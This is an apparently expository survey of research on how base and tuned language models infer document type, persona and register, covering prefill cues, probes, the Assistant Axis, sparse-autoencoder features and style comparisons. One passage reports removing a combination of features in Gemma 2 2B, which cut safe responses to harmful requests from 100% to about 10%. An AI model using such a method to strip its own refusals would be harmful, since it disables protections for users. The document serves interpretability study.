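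"Okay" gives no information about mathematics, so its effect probably comes from the training data. Olmo's midtraining data include synthetic reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions produced by other models, and 83% of these traces begin with "Okay". To test whether this matters, Wang and colleagues changed the data and repeated part of the midtraining, starting each time from the same checkpoint and using the same 10 billion tokens in the same order.

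In one version, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. In another, they also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a set of short question-and-answer documents. The table gives the resulting MATH-500 scores. Each prefilled word came after a full stop and a blank line:

| Prefilled word | Original data | "Okay" renamed "chicken" | "Okay" also used for questions |
|---|---|---|---|
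| None | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Okay | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| Chicken | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| Hmm | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |

With the original data, "Chicken" led the model to make up a problem about chicken nuggets. After the renaming, "Chicken" worked almost as well as "Okay". The scores are low because the model had only a tenth of the usual midtraining. When the researchers made the same change to all 100 billion tokens, the model scored 76.9% with "Chicken", compared with 18.2% for the model trained on the original data.

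"Okay" still improved accuracy after it was removed from the midtraining data. It had also done so before midtraining, so the model had probably learned the association from its pretraining text. But the model now rarely produced the word on its own, and the probability of "Okay" after the blank line fell from 0.15 to about one in two million. When "Okay" also replaced "Question:", the model wrote a new, unrelated question.

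Bayes' rule helps explain the difference. Using "okay" to introduce questions gave the model evidence that the word belongs in quizzes, while removing it from all the data gave no new evidence about where it belongs.

The changes had side effects. The score without any prefilled word rose from 13.8% to 23.3% after the renaming, and the model more often began by writing out a solution. The researchers didn't establish why.

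"Chicken" also kept its ordinary meaning in many contexts. After the renaming, the model still continued "A chicken is a" with "bird". But when "Chicken" began a paragraph, the model often treated it as the start of a reasoning trace, even if no problem came before it.

In a similar experiment, the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the midtraining data. The instruction "Think duck duck goose" then scored 16.5%, up from 6.4%. "Think step by step" scored 14.9%, up from 12.2%. These scores are low, but they suggest that an instruction's effect can depend on the texts it appeared with in training as well as its meaning.

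The "chicken" result also held for SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model whose reasoning traces made up only 0.55% of the training tokens in this experiment. Renaming raised its score with "Chicken" from 1.1% to 11.7%, compared with 19.0% for "Okay".

### Internal states and the position of a cue

Wang and colleagues also examined whether different openings made Olmo's internal states resemble those for different kinds of training text. They collected the model's internal states for 12,738 documents from eight groups, such as reasoning traces, code, web pages and short questions and answers. For a sample of tokens in each response, they found the ten most similar states in this collection and noted which groups those states came from.

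Opening a response with "Okay" shifted the matches towards reasoning traces, "To" towards explanatory mathematics, and "Answer" towards short questions and answers. The writing changed accordingly. Phrases about checking the work appeared in 97% of responses that began with "Okay", but only 5% of those that began with "To".

Responses that resembled the right documents weren't always correct. "Problem" shifted the matches towards texts about how to plan a solution, but only 6.3% of these responses were correct. In one, the model restated the problem and listed the steps but never carried them out. The comparison is also fairly rough, since the same method correctly identified which group a training document came from 67% of the time. Similarity, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the model uses the information.

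The effect of "Okay" depended on where it appeared. Inserting it at the start of the first or second paragraph raised accuracy from 38% to about 70%, but inserting it at the start of any of the next four paragraphs lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%. In every position, the model's internal states moved towards those for reasoning traces, but the shift lasted only when the word came early.

Something similar happened in ordinary web pages. When a paragraph began with "Okay", 79% of the matches at that word came from reasoning traces, but this fell to 5% within eight tokens. This is roughly what one would expect if the model combined the word with the rest of the page, which gives strong evidence that it isn't a reasoning trace. It doesn't explain why inserting the word late made the mathematics worse than leaving it out. Perhaps the word interrupted solutions that were already going well.

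### Models without an effective cue

None of the openings that Wang and colleagues tried raised Llama-3.1-8B's MATH-500 score above 2%. The model usually gave no answer that the scoring program could find. Four worked examples raised its score to 18.7%, but adding "Okay" after them lowered it to 15.3%.

"Okay" also lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 63.3% to 60.0%. Liu and colleagues had found that this model already wrote out solutions without any special opening.

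If a cue works because of the training data, its effect should differ between models. Llama's training data may have included fewer reasoning traces, or none that started with these words. But Llama may also have been worse at mathematics, so the failure isn't strong evidence for this explanation.

Wang and colleagues note that the effect may be unusually strong in models like Olmo, because synthetic traces so often begin with the same few words. Text by many people is likely to vary more, so most kinds of document probably have no opening word as informative.

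### Yes-or-no answers as clues to a character

A prefix can also reveal what sort of character is speaking. In *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, Radmard (2025) tested whether a language model could infer this from answers to nonsensical questions, such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?"

Radmard first told a model to play one of two characters, one that gave harmful advice on a single subject, such as sport, or one that gave good advice. After the model had answered some ordinary questions in character, Radmard asked it the nonsensical ones and recorded how likely it was to answer "Yes" or "No". He then selected the questions that best separated the two characters, along with the answers that were relatively more typical of each.

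A new conversation contained only these questions and answers, with no description of the character. In most cases, the harmful character's answers made harmful advice later in the conversation more probable than random answers to the same questions did. Because the questions were the same and the weights didn't change, the information had to come from the pattern of answers. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* distinguishes this from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from apparently unrelated training data.

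The effect was most consistent in Mistral Small 24B Instruct, a tuned model. Results were more mixed for the other model, which Radmard calls Llama 3.1 8B. That name could refer to either a base or a tuned version. Radmard also made the effect easier to find by using only the most revealing questions and by measuring the probability of prewritten advice instead of having the model write its own. The answers may be informative only to the model that produced them, since nobody would know how a person who gives bad sports advice would answer a question about teaspoons.

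Radmard also repeated the first step without describing the character, so the model saw only the harmful advice before the nonsensical questions. In the Mistral model, the resulting answers then made harmful advice less probable in the new conversation, which is harder to explain. Radmard suggests that the model had become defensive after seeing dangerous advice with no explanation, and that its answers conveyed this attitude instead. This is a guess, but it illustrates how a model may infer a different character from the one an experimenter has in mind.

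Some answers reveal more than others. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) tested two tuned models, from the Llama and Qwen families, on five personas, including a narcissist and someone interested in science. If only one of the five would agree with a statement, a "Yes" identifies that persona and provides log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of information, while a "No" rules out only that persona and provides log₂ (5/4), or about 0.3 bits. It would take several informative "No" answers to provide as much evidence as one "Yes".

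### Inference or learned association

The "chicken" experiment shows that a model can learn to associate an arbitrary word with reasoning. The model could still be inferring what kind of document it is in, because using a word as evidence requires learning which documents it tends to appear in, and changing the training data changes which documents those are. It remains uncertain whether the word directly triggers a particular way of writing or whether the model combines it with other evidence about the kind of document.

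The results for "Hmm" are evidence against the simplest form of direct association. Only 13 of 148,607 reasoning traces began with "Hmm", yet it worked about as well as "Okay", which began more than 120,000. The model must have learned the effect of "Hmm" from something other than the first words of these traces. "Hmm" also appears inside traces, and the model already continued it in a hesitant, thoughtful way before midtraining.

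*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) found some evidence of inference in Alpaca, a tuned model. Before Alpaca began answering a question, probes of its internal states could partly predict whether its answer would be true. The probes were most accurate once the model had read the whole question, and no better than chance when it had read only the instruction that came before every question. The researchers think the model inferred from the question's style or false assumptions whether a truthful person would be answering. The probes might also have detected which questions were difficult.

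In the "chicken" experiment, "chicken" replaced "okay" in complete reasoning traces, so the model saw the word together with everything it later produced. This isn't quite the test described earlier, in which a symbol that had only ever preceded lists of ingredients might also make "Preheat the oven" more likely. A closer test would replace "okay" only in traces about mathematics and then check whether "chicken" also improved programming.

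SmolLM3 provides better evidence that the surrounding text matters. Its reasoning traces begin with a tag that marks the start of thinking. For one version, Wang and colleagues increased the share of traces to 10%, started them with "Chicken" instead of "Okay", and used "Okay" to introduce questions elsewhere. "Okay" then scored only 2.4% after a blank line, but 25.0% after the thinking tag, about the same as "Chicken" there. A direct association between "Okay" and quiz questions would have lowered both scores. The model had seen no examples of "Okay" after the tag in this stage of training, which is evidence against it having learned a separate response to each combination of tag and word.

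## Probing studies: traces of document type inside the network

If a base model infers what kind of document it is in, its internal states should contain information about the document type. Wang and colleagues looked for this information by comparing the states behind "Okay" responses with those for training documents. A more common method is to train a probe.

### How a probe works

At every token, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, called activations. A probe classifies a text from these numbers, and the simplest kind is linear. For each category k, it calculates

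score(k) = w(k) · h + b(k)

Here h is the list of activations, w(k) is a list of weights of the same length, and b(k) is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The probe picks the category with the highest score. Researchers fit the weights on labelled texts without changing the network, then test the probe on new texts.

A probe can succeed even if the network has learned nothing about genre, because activations depend on the words of the text. The probe could learn that "whisk" suggests a recipe, as a classifier reading the text directly would. As a control, researchers can train another probe on a copy of the network with random weights, whose activations also carry information about the words. If the probe on the trained network does better, the network's training has made document type easier to read from the activations.

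### Genre in Mistral-7B

In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) used this control to look for genre in Mistral-7B. For one dataset, they gave 669 prompts to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a tuned model. GPT-4 Turbo divided the resulting texts into passages and labelled each as instructional, explanatory, narrative, speech or code. People then checked the labels and removed the wrong ones. For a second, the researchers merged CORE's detailed categories into eight broader ones, such as news report, opinion and personal blog.

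They averaged the activations over all the tokens in each text and trained several standard classifiers on every layer. The best F1 score was 0.98 on the synthetic passages and 0.71 on CORE. The classifiers beat the random-weight control on both datasets and did better in deeper layers, where the network has had more steps to combine information from different words.

The 0.98 is weak evidence about ordinary documents. One tuned model wrote all the passages, probably in a fairly regular style for each category, and code looks unlike the other categories. The labels are also debatable. GPT-4 Turbo labelled one paragraph of a story about an inventor "explanatory", apparently because it describes the gears and pendulums of his machine.

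The categories may differ in topic too. A probe could identify sports reports, for example, from their subject alone. The random-weight control doesn't rule this out, because training presumably makes topics easier for a probe to detect as well. A stricter test would train the probe on news and opinion pages about some topics and test it on pages about others.

Averaging also hides when the information appears, because the average includes tokens from the end of the document. A base model needs to identify the genre early to continue the document well. The researchers also call the probed model only "Mistral-7B", which could mean the base or the tuned version.

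### Player skill in chess games

Chess offers a cleaner test of whether a model infers something about the people behind a text, because players have numerical ratings. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) probed a model trained to predict the next character in game records. Knowing the players' skill would help the model predict their moves, since weak players make more mistakes.

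Karvonen first trained a probe to predict the white player's Elo rating, a standard measure of chess strength, between turns 25 and 35, because earlier moves reveal too little. But even a probe on a network with random weights was off by only 215 points on average, because most of the ratings fell in a narrow range. Karvonen therefore switched to distinguishing players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. Here the probe on the trained network did much better than the one on the random network.

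Karvonen hypothesizes that the network estimates skill while it works out the possible next moves, and that the final layers use the estimate to choose between them. Karvonen also altered the skill estimate inside the network to test whether it affects the choice of move.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the characters that language models play by reading and altering activations in tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. At the start of each conversation, the researchers instructed the model to play one of 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester or an oracle. The model then answered 240 questions that different characters would answer differently. With five versions of the instructions, each role had 1,200 responses. After another model had filtered out responses that didn't fit the role, the researchers averaged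 the activations over the rest.

They compared these averages using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. When a model answered as itself, its activations were close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as

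axis = average activations as the Assistant − average activations in the other roles

To test its effect, they used steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes. In one test, they told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from. Without steering, Qwen answered that it was a language model developed in China. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering in that direction made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose. Steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful answers to prompts telling the models to play harmful characters.

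Two tests suggest that base models already contain something like this axis. In the first, Gemma's base model was given the responses that the tuned version had written in its various roles, and its activations varied in nearly the same main directions as the tuned version's. In the second, Lu and colleagues extracted the axis from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the models described more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a spiritual or religious purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters and that post-training added other associations, such as being an AI.

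The first test used texts from tuned models, and the second used a direction from tuned models, so neither shows that Assistant-like characters would stand out when a base model reads ordinary documents. The evidence is therefore slightly weaker than Marks and colleagues' claim that the same axis exists before post-training.

### Persona drift

A post-trained model's position on the axis can change during a conversation. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The post-trained models stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI.

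The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% in how far it had moved from the previous response. The models' position seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on gradual "drift". In this respect, a tuned model still resembles a base model continuing a prefix.

Positions further from the Assistant were moderately associated with harmful answers in the next turn (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). Distance doesn't fully explain harmful answers, though, since a demon gave them more often than an angel even though the two are about equally far from the Assistant.

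The researchers reduced this harm with activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis and τ is the minimum. The formula adds back the difference when h · v is below τ and otherwise changes nothing. In Qwen and Llama, capping several layers reduced harmful answers to the prompts with harmful characters by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

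### Do base-model features carry over?

Another way to compare base and tuned models is to break their activations down into features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) writes each list of activations as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a dictionary of thousands. Ideally, each direction is a feature that stands for one concept, such as Python code. If a dictionary trained on a base model also describes the tuned model well, the two models probably represent many of the same concepts. An early test, *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, found that base-model dictionaries described the tuned versions of Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model well, but not the tuned version of the first Gemma 2B.

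In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on six base models and measured how much of the variation in the activations each dictionary failed to capture. The uncaptured variation rose by about 5% when the base models processed chats instead of web text, and by another 2% to 3% when the tuned models processed the chats. The change in the kind of text therefore had a larger effect than post-training. For the Qwen2.5 models, the uncaptured variation rose hardly at all, which the researchers attribute to the many conversations in the base models' training data.

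Post-training can change when a dictionary's features are active, even when the dictionary carries over. On web text, the base and tuned models had clearly different activations for about 13% to 17% of tokens. Of the features active in either model at these tokens, only 10% to 50% were active in both. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. Some reused features represent kinds of character, such as the "toxic persona" feature that other researchers have linked to emergent misalignment.

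They tested the idea on refusals in Gemma 2 2B. They chose the 64 features from the base model's dictionary that responded most to harmful requests in the tuned model, then combined them to approximate a direction known to control refusal. Removing this combination reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. When they instead chose the 64 features that responded most in the base model, the share fell only to about 70%. The two sets had just five features in common.

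The tuned model therefore seems to refuse partly by using existing features in a new situation. But the combination matched the refusal direction only loosely, with a similarity of 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match, so refusal may also depend on something missing from the base model's dictionary.

### Features found only in tuned models

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, looked for features that chat-tuning adds to a model. They used a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features for two models at once and gives each feature a separate vector in each model. If a feature's vector in the base model is close to zero, the feature appears to belong only to the tuned model.

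The original training method exaggerates the number of these features. It penalises the length of each direction, so it can erase one that makes a small but real contribution in the base model. It can also split a shared concept into two features, one for each model. A newer method avoids most of these errors by limiting how many features can be active at once. Minder and colleagues checked each supposedly new feature by measuring how well it explained the base model's activations:

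| Tuned model | New features, original method | False | New features, newer method | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |

Gemma's 134 features are about 0.2% of a dictionary of 73,728 features. Several respond to situations that matter mainly to an assistant, such as a user stating something false. One responds much more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?". About 40% of the 134 are active mainly on the chat template's markers.

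The researchers also compared each of two already-tuned models with a version trained further, one on medical text and the other by reinforcement learning on reasoning. Using the newer method, they found no new features in either further-trained version.

Tuning may change behaviour substantially even if it adds few new features. Minder and colleagues fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the tuned model and measured the gap between the resulting predictions and those of the intact tuned model. Replacing the base activations with the dictionary's version of the tuned activations closed 78% of the gap near the start of the response but only 59% over the whole response, where the part of the activations that the dictionary couldn't describe had at least as much effect. Using the tuned model's activations only at the template markers closed about as much of the gap as adding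 roughly 1,600 of the features most specific to that model.

The method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations. Marks and colleagues add that features learned in pretraining may be easier for people to interpret than those learned later, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

### Recognising self-generated text

One difference that appears after post-training concerns text the model wrote itself. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured it using entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next token:

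H = −Σ p log p, summed over all tokens

Entropy is zero when the model is certain. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and two equally likely tokens give 0.69 nats.

The tuned Llama 3.1 70B was given answers that it and four other tuned models had written to the same 20 prompts. Its predictions had the lowest entropy on its own answers. Each of the other four models also had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so the result was not just because Llama writes predictable text. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion.

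Llama's base model showed almost no difference between the same texts. However, the "own" answers came from the tuned version, so this doesn't test whether the base model recognises its own writing. An experiment with Olmo-3 32B is a better test, because each checkpoint read text it had generated. Olmo's base model also showed essentially no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the effect appeared only when the text was in the assistant's turn. After DPO, it also appeared in the user's turn and without a template, and reinforcement learning made it stronger.

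Lower entropy doesn't require the model to represent authorship. G. and Lindsey found that a model's entropy tends to fall after unsurprising tokens, even in the base Llama model. Post-training may make the assistant's words less surprising to the model. That would lower its entropy, making the next words less surprising too.

Tuned models can also answer questions about authorship. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, asked the tuned Llama model whether it had written various one-sentence summaries. It gave a probability of about 0.85 to having written its own and close to zero to having written those by people. It gave similarly high probabilities for its base model's summaries, so it wasn't identifying its own writing precisely. It also denied writing famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, even though they were very easy for it to predict, so predictability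 can't be the only cue.

G. speculates that the model compares how probable a text is under different characters, as Bayes' rule requires. In one experiment, Llama wrote answers as a pirate, a detective and a drill sergeant, then read them with instructions to be a helpful assistant. Over the first 20 tokens, the answers were two to three times as surprising as under the original instructions. By the 80th token, the gap had narrowed. A model that was gradually inferring the character would show this pattern, but so would one that only adapted to the wording.

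### What decoding, steering and transfer can establish

Information that researchers can decode from a model's activations may have little effect on its output. G. and Lindsey could decode the entropy of Llama's output from its activations, but steering along the corresponding direction barely changed that entropy. Steering along a direction for how surprising the latest token was had a clear effect.

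Steering shows that a direction can change the output, but not that it normally controls it. With strong steering along one entropy-related direction, G. could make Llama claim or deny writing nearly every summary, regardless of who wrote it. Yet none of the directions G. measured predicted the model's ordinary answers very well, with correlations of at most about 0.6. Strong steering may also produce activations that never occur in normal use, which could explain the mystical prose at the far end of the Assistant Axis.

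Feature transfer shows that one dictionary can describe two models. But the same feature may still have different effects in each model, and the parts the dictionary misses may matter.

None of these studies steered a base model from one genre to another. Lu and colleagues came closest, but they changed the character speaking. A direct test would be to find a direction for news reports in a base model, add it while the model continues a recipe, and check whether past tenses, dates and quotations appear.

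## Text comparisons: how base and tuned models differ in register and variety

Researchers can test whether a model has picked up a document's register by having it continue the document and comparing the result with what the human author wrote next. They can apply Biber's feature counts to both texts to see which features the model gets wrong and by how much. Giving the same opening to a base model and its tuned version also shows what post-training changes.

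### Continuing a human text

Milička and colleagues built their benchmark this way from 500 British texts of about 2,000 words each, including press reports, academic prose, mysteries and romances. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek received the first 500 words of each text and wrote a continuation. Software then scored the continuation and the rest of the human text on Biber's six dimensions.

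Human texts also change as they go on, so the researchers measured each model's error against the differences between the two parts of the human texts:

score = average of (human continuation − model continuation) / standard error of (human continuation − human opening)

A score of zero on a dimension means the model's continuations match the human ones on average. The overall score treats the six scores as coordinates and measures their distance from zero. The scores are measured in standard errors, which shrink as the number of texts grows, so the scores look larger than the differences behind them. With 500 texts, a score of 22 corresponds to about one standard deviation of the differences within human texts.

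In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts. Its average shift was about as large as the one between the two parts of the human texts. Davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, also did well, especially on the third dimension, where most models failed. Most of the models tested were tuned, and these tended to shift in the same directions, towards informational prose on the first dimension, towards explicit reference on the third and away from abstract style on the fifth. Scores on the narrative dimension hardly changed. Changing the temperature had no systematic effect.

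One of the texts is a memoir whose author recalls saying "Hope so!" as a kind of apology in advance. Llama's continuation kept the hesitant, reflective tone. GPT-4.5, a tuned model, wrote that real hope "is brave, grounding, life-giving" and kept adding adjectives.

Errors can cancel out in an average, so a model that wrote every text in the average style of the corpus would score zero without matching any genre. Milička and colleagues therefore also plotted individual texts. Davinci-002's errors were not strongly linked to genre. The tuned Llama failed completely on some texts, which all received nearly the same scores.

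The plots also showed a difference between the text-completion and chat versions of GPT-3.5. Their press reports and academic prose scored about the same, but their fiction differed on the first two dimensions. Fiction may differ most because it is furthest from what an assistant normally writes. This isn't quite a comparison of a base and a tuned model, because the completion version had also gone through instruction tuning, as Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) point out in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*.

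The benchmark prompted base and tuned models differently, which confounds every comparison between them. The base models received only the human text. Tuned models tended to summarise that text, evaluate it or answer questions in it, as if a user had sent it. The researchers therefore told them to continue in the same manner and style, to write at least 5,000 words and not to worry about facts. Some of the drift could come from this instruction and the chat format around it.

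Instructions can also change a model's style considerably without any change to its weights. The researchers gave the chat version of GPT-3.5 the long set of instructions that ChatGPT used at the time, followed by the request to continue the text. Its style shifted by a similar amount in every genre and ended up closer to GPT-4's than to its own style with the short instruction.

No model did as well in Czech. The best, Claude 3 Opus, had an overall score of nearly 40, almost as bad as the worst English scores. The extra dimensions and larger sample of 676 texts alone would raise a Czech score by about a third, but the gap is much larger. The Czech results are little evidence about base models, because Llama and davinci-002 produced no usable text. Base models tended to repeat themselves or switch to English, even after 500 words of Czech.

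### The grammar of tuned models

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, used a similar design with 8,290 English texts, ranging from podcast transcripts to academic articles. They gave each model about 500 words and asked for 500 more in the same style. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 in two sizes. GPT-4o differed most clearly from people in its grammar:

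| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | "Smiling, she left." | 5.3 times |
| "That" clauses as subjects | "That he left surprised us." | 2.6 times |
| Nouns made from verbs or adjectives | "development" | 2.1 times |
| Phrases joined by "and" | "calm and patient" | 1.9 times |
| Passives that name no agent | "The door was locked." | about half |

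The tuned Llama models also overused the first four features, while the base models stayed close to the human rates. This fits the drift in the previous benchmark, because nouns such as "development" count towards explicit reference on Biber's third dimension, and passives count towards abstract style on the fifth. In both studies, larger models were not consistently closer to human writing than smaller ones.

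Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, and the word appeared in 23% of its texts, whatever their genre. The base models' most overused words were mostly accidents. Llama 3 8B, for example, used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because one text repeated the name 308 times.

Base models don't write exactly like people. A simple classifier using Biber's features distinguished their text from human text about 75% of the time, compared with well over 90% for the tuned models. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* found that early base models used more pronouns, numbers and symbols than journalists did, and fewer nouns and adjectives. Those models were given only a headline and the first three words of an article, which may have been weaker evidence that the text was for a newspaper than a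 longer prefix would have been.

Tuned models can change the register of a text even when they are given a complete human draft. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with language models contained 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. Models asked to make only minimal edits still cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, whereas people revising essays usually changed the frequency of each word class by less than 5%. A lack of evidence about the register can't explain the models' changes, since they could have left most of the text alone.

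Adding extra headings is another habit that seems to come from tuning. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, reports that base models use no more headings and markup than human authors do. When Freeburg removed all the headings from a piece of prose, the models didn't put any back. They do use headings in documents that normally have them, such as a worked solution to a school mathematics problem.

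Tuned models may also use less varied grammar. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues analysed opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles and model-written versions of them (*More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, 2026). Newer tuned models used less varied sentence structures than older base models, and much less varied grammatical word types. They also avoided specifics such as names, dates and measurements. But the two groups of models also differ in age, size and training data, and only the tuned models received instructions to write as a professional journalist.

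### Describing a situation instead of supplying a text

A model that continues a text can carry on the patterns already in it. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether models could work out the right register from a description of a situation. For a story, the prompt told the model that it was taking part in an online writing forum and gave it another member's story idea. The other registers were conversation, academic writing, how-to articles and news.

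The researchers measured how far each model was from human writing using maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the distributions of all 67 of Biber's features in two collections of texts, so a model can't do well just by matching the averages. As a baseline, they repeatedly compared two random samples of 600 human texts.

All seven models fell outside the human range in every register. Conversation was especially hard, and every model sounded less involved than real speakers. Qwen models came closest on conversation, stories and news, while Apertus came closest on academic writing and how-to articles. Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only a little. In every register except conversation, the models' texts tended to vary less than people's.

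Like Reinhart and colleagues, Nieth and colleagues found that models overused participial clauses and nouns made from verbs, except in Qwen's stories. Their results differ from those of Milička and colleagues' continuation benchmark in two ways. Models from the same family wrote alike, whereas in the benchmark models from the same company often did not. All the models except Apertus also made academic writing more narrative than people do, although narrativity was one of the easiest dimensions to match when continuing a text. A model can infer how much narration is appropriate from a 500-word sample, but may not be able to from a description of the situation.

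The study included only tuned models, because base models often don't follow instructions. It therefore can't show that tuning caused the differences. Apertus came closer to human writing than Llama 3.3 in four of the five registers. Its developers fine-tuned it on about 4 million examples, compared with more than 10 million for Llama. Nieth and colleagues suggest that using fewer examples may have contributed to this result, but the two models differ in many other ways.

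### Comparing models token by token

Comparing a base model with its tuned version token by token shows where they would make different choices, which counts over whole texts don't reveal. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, the paper that introduced the URIAL prompt. They had the tuned Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 requests, always picking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the response so far, then looked up how it ranked the token the tuned model had picked.

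That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2%. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. Most of the tokens that the base model ranked lower were matters of style, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and the "1" at the start of a list. Words of refusal and apology were also common among them. The base model would have picked most of the factual words too, such as "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length in one answer.

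The two models' choices differed most at the start. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice ranked on average among the base model's top five, and the differences continued to shrink. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant. This is why the answers in URIAL's three examples affirm the question, give detailed points and end with a summary. In the researchers' evaluation, base models with this prompt could match or beat tuned ones.

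Some of the high agreement is expected, because grammar and the preceding words often leave only one likely token. The base model was also always continuing text that the tuned model had written. By the tenth token, that text already looked like an assistant's answer, so later agreement shows that the base model can continue such an answer, not that it would have begun one.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested how much of tuning comes down to a preference for certain words. They retrained only the last layer of the base Llama 2, which turns the network's final internal state into a score for each token. The training target was the tuned model's probabilities. The rest of the network stayed the same, so the model processed the text as before but could choose its words differently. The table shows results for the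 7-billion-parameter model:

| Version | School mathematics | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% |
| Base model with URIAL | 4.9% | 41% |
| Base model with retrained last layer | 14.0% | 66% |
| Tuned model | 23.0% | 68% |

The new layer also stopped the model from giving harmful or toxic answers in the safety tests. It removed nearly all of the difference from the tuned model in the first ten or so tokens, but less in later tokens. Chen and colleagues conclude that much, but not all, of tuning is superficial in this sense.

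One problem was to find the total cost of three orders of pastries, priced by the dozen. The base model wrote the heading "Solution" and added up the three prices without multiplying by the number of dozens. With the new last layer, it began "To find the total cost", multiplied correctly and got $204, $160 and $330, but gave their sum as $894. The tuned model used much the same layout and got the right total, $694.

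### How a few tokens change a whole text

An early token can determine what kind of document follows. In the pastry problem, the models first differed in whether they chose a heading marker or "To". Suppose 90% of answers that start with "To" become step-by-step explanations, compared with 10% of those that start with a heading. If tuning raises the probability of "To" from 0.1 to 0.9, and a heading is the only alternative, the share of step-by-step explanations rises from 18% to 82%. This can happen without any other change to the model, because it continues whatever kind of document its first word implies.

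Small disagreements also add up, so a base model generating text on its own would usually diverge from the tuned model's text within a sentence. If the base model's first choice matched the tuned model's at 77.7% of positions, and each position were independent, it would match at all of the first ten positions only 8% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the models disagree most at the start.

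Registers also differ in how often uncommon features occur, so a text's register can change with only a few changes in word choice. Suppose people use two participial clauses per 1,000 words. At GPT-4o's relative rate, that becomes 10.6, or about nine more. Once a sentence contains "Bryan, leaning on his", a base model would probably continue the clause much as GPT-4o would. A token-by-token comparison might therefore show only about nine differences in 1,000 words, while a count of Biber's features would show participial clauses at five times the human rate.

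### The branching factor

Two models can rank the same token first and still differ greatly in how varied their writing is. If one gives the token a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.95, the first will usually write something else and the second almost never will. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this with the branching factor:

branching factor = exp(average entropy per token)

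It gives the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it actually is. The researchers estimated it from 50 responses to each prompt, after removing the least probable tokens at each step.

In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, the tuned models' branching factors were two to five times lower overall. The gap was widest at the start of a response, where the branching factor could be 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the tuned model. If those values held for five tokens, the base model would have the equivalent of about 250,000 equally likely openings and the tuned model between two and three. The tuned models received their prompts in a chat template, so the differences reflect both the weights and the format.

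Both kinds of model became more predictable as they wrote. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) describes a test of whether tuning causes this. Replacing the text a model had written with random tokens made its branching factor jump, then fall again as the model continued. This happened in both base and tuned models, so narrowing over the course of a text seems to be a general property of language models. The narrowing could come from a model gradually settling on a kind of document, or merely from it repeating its own phrasing.

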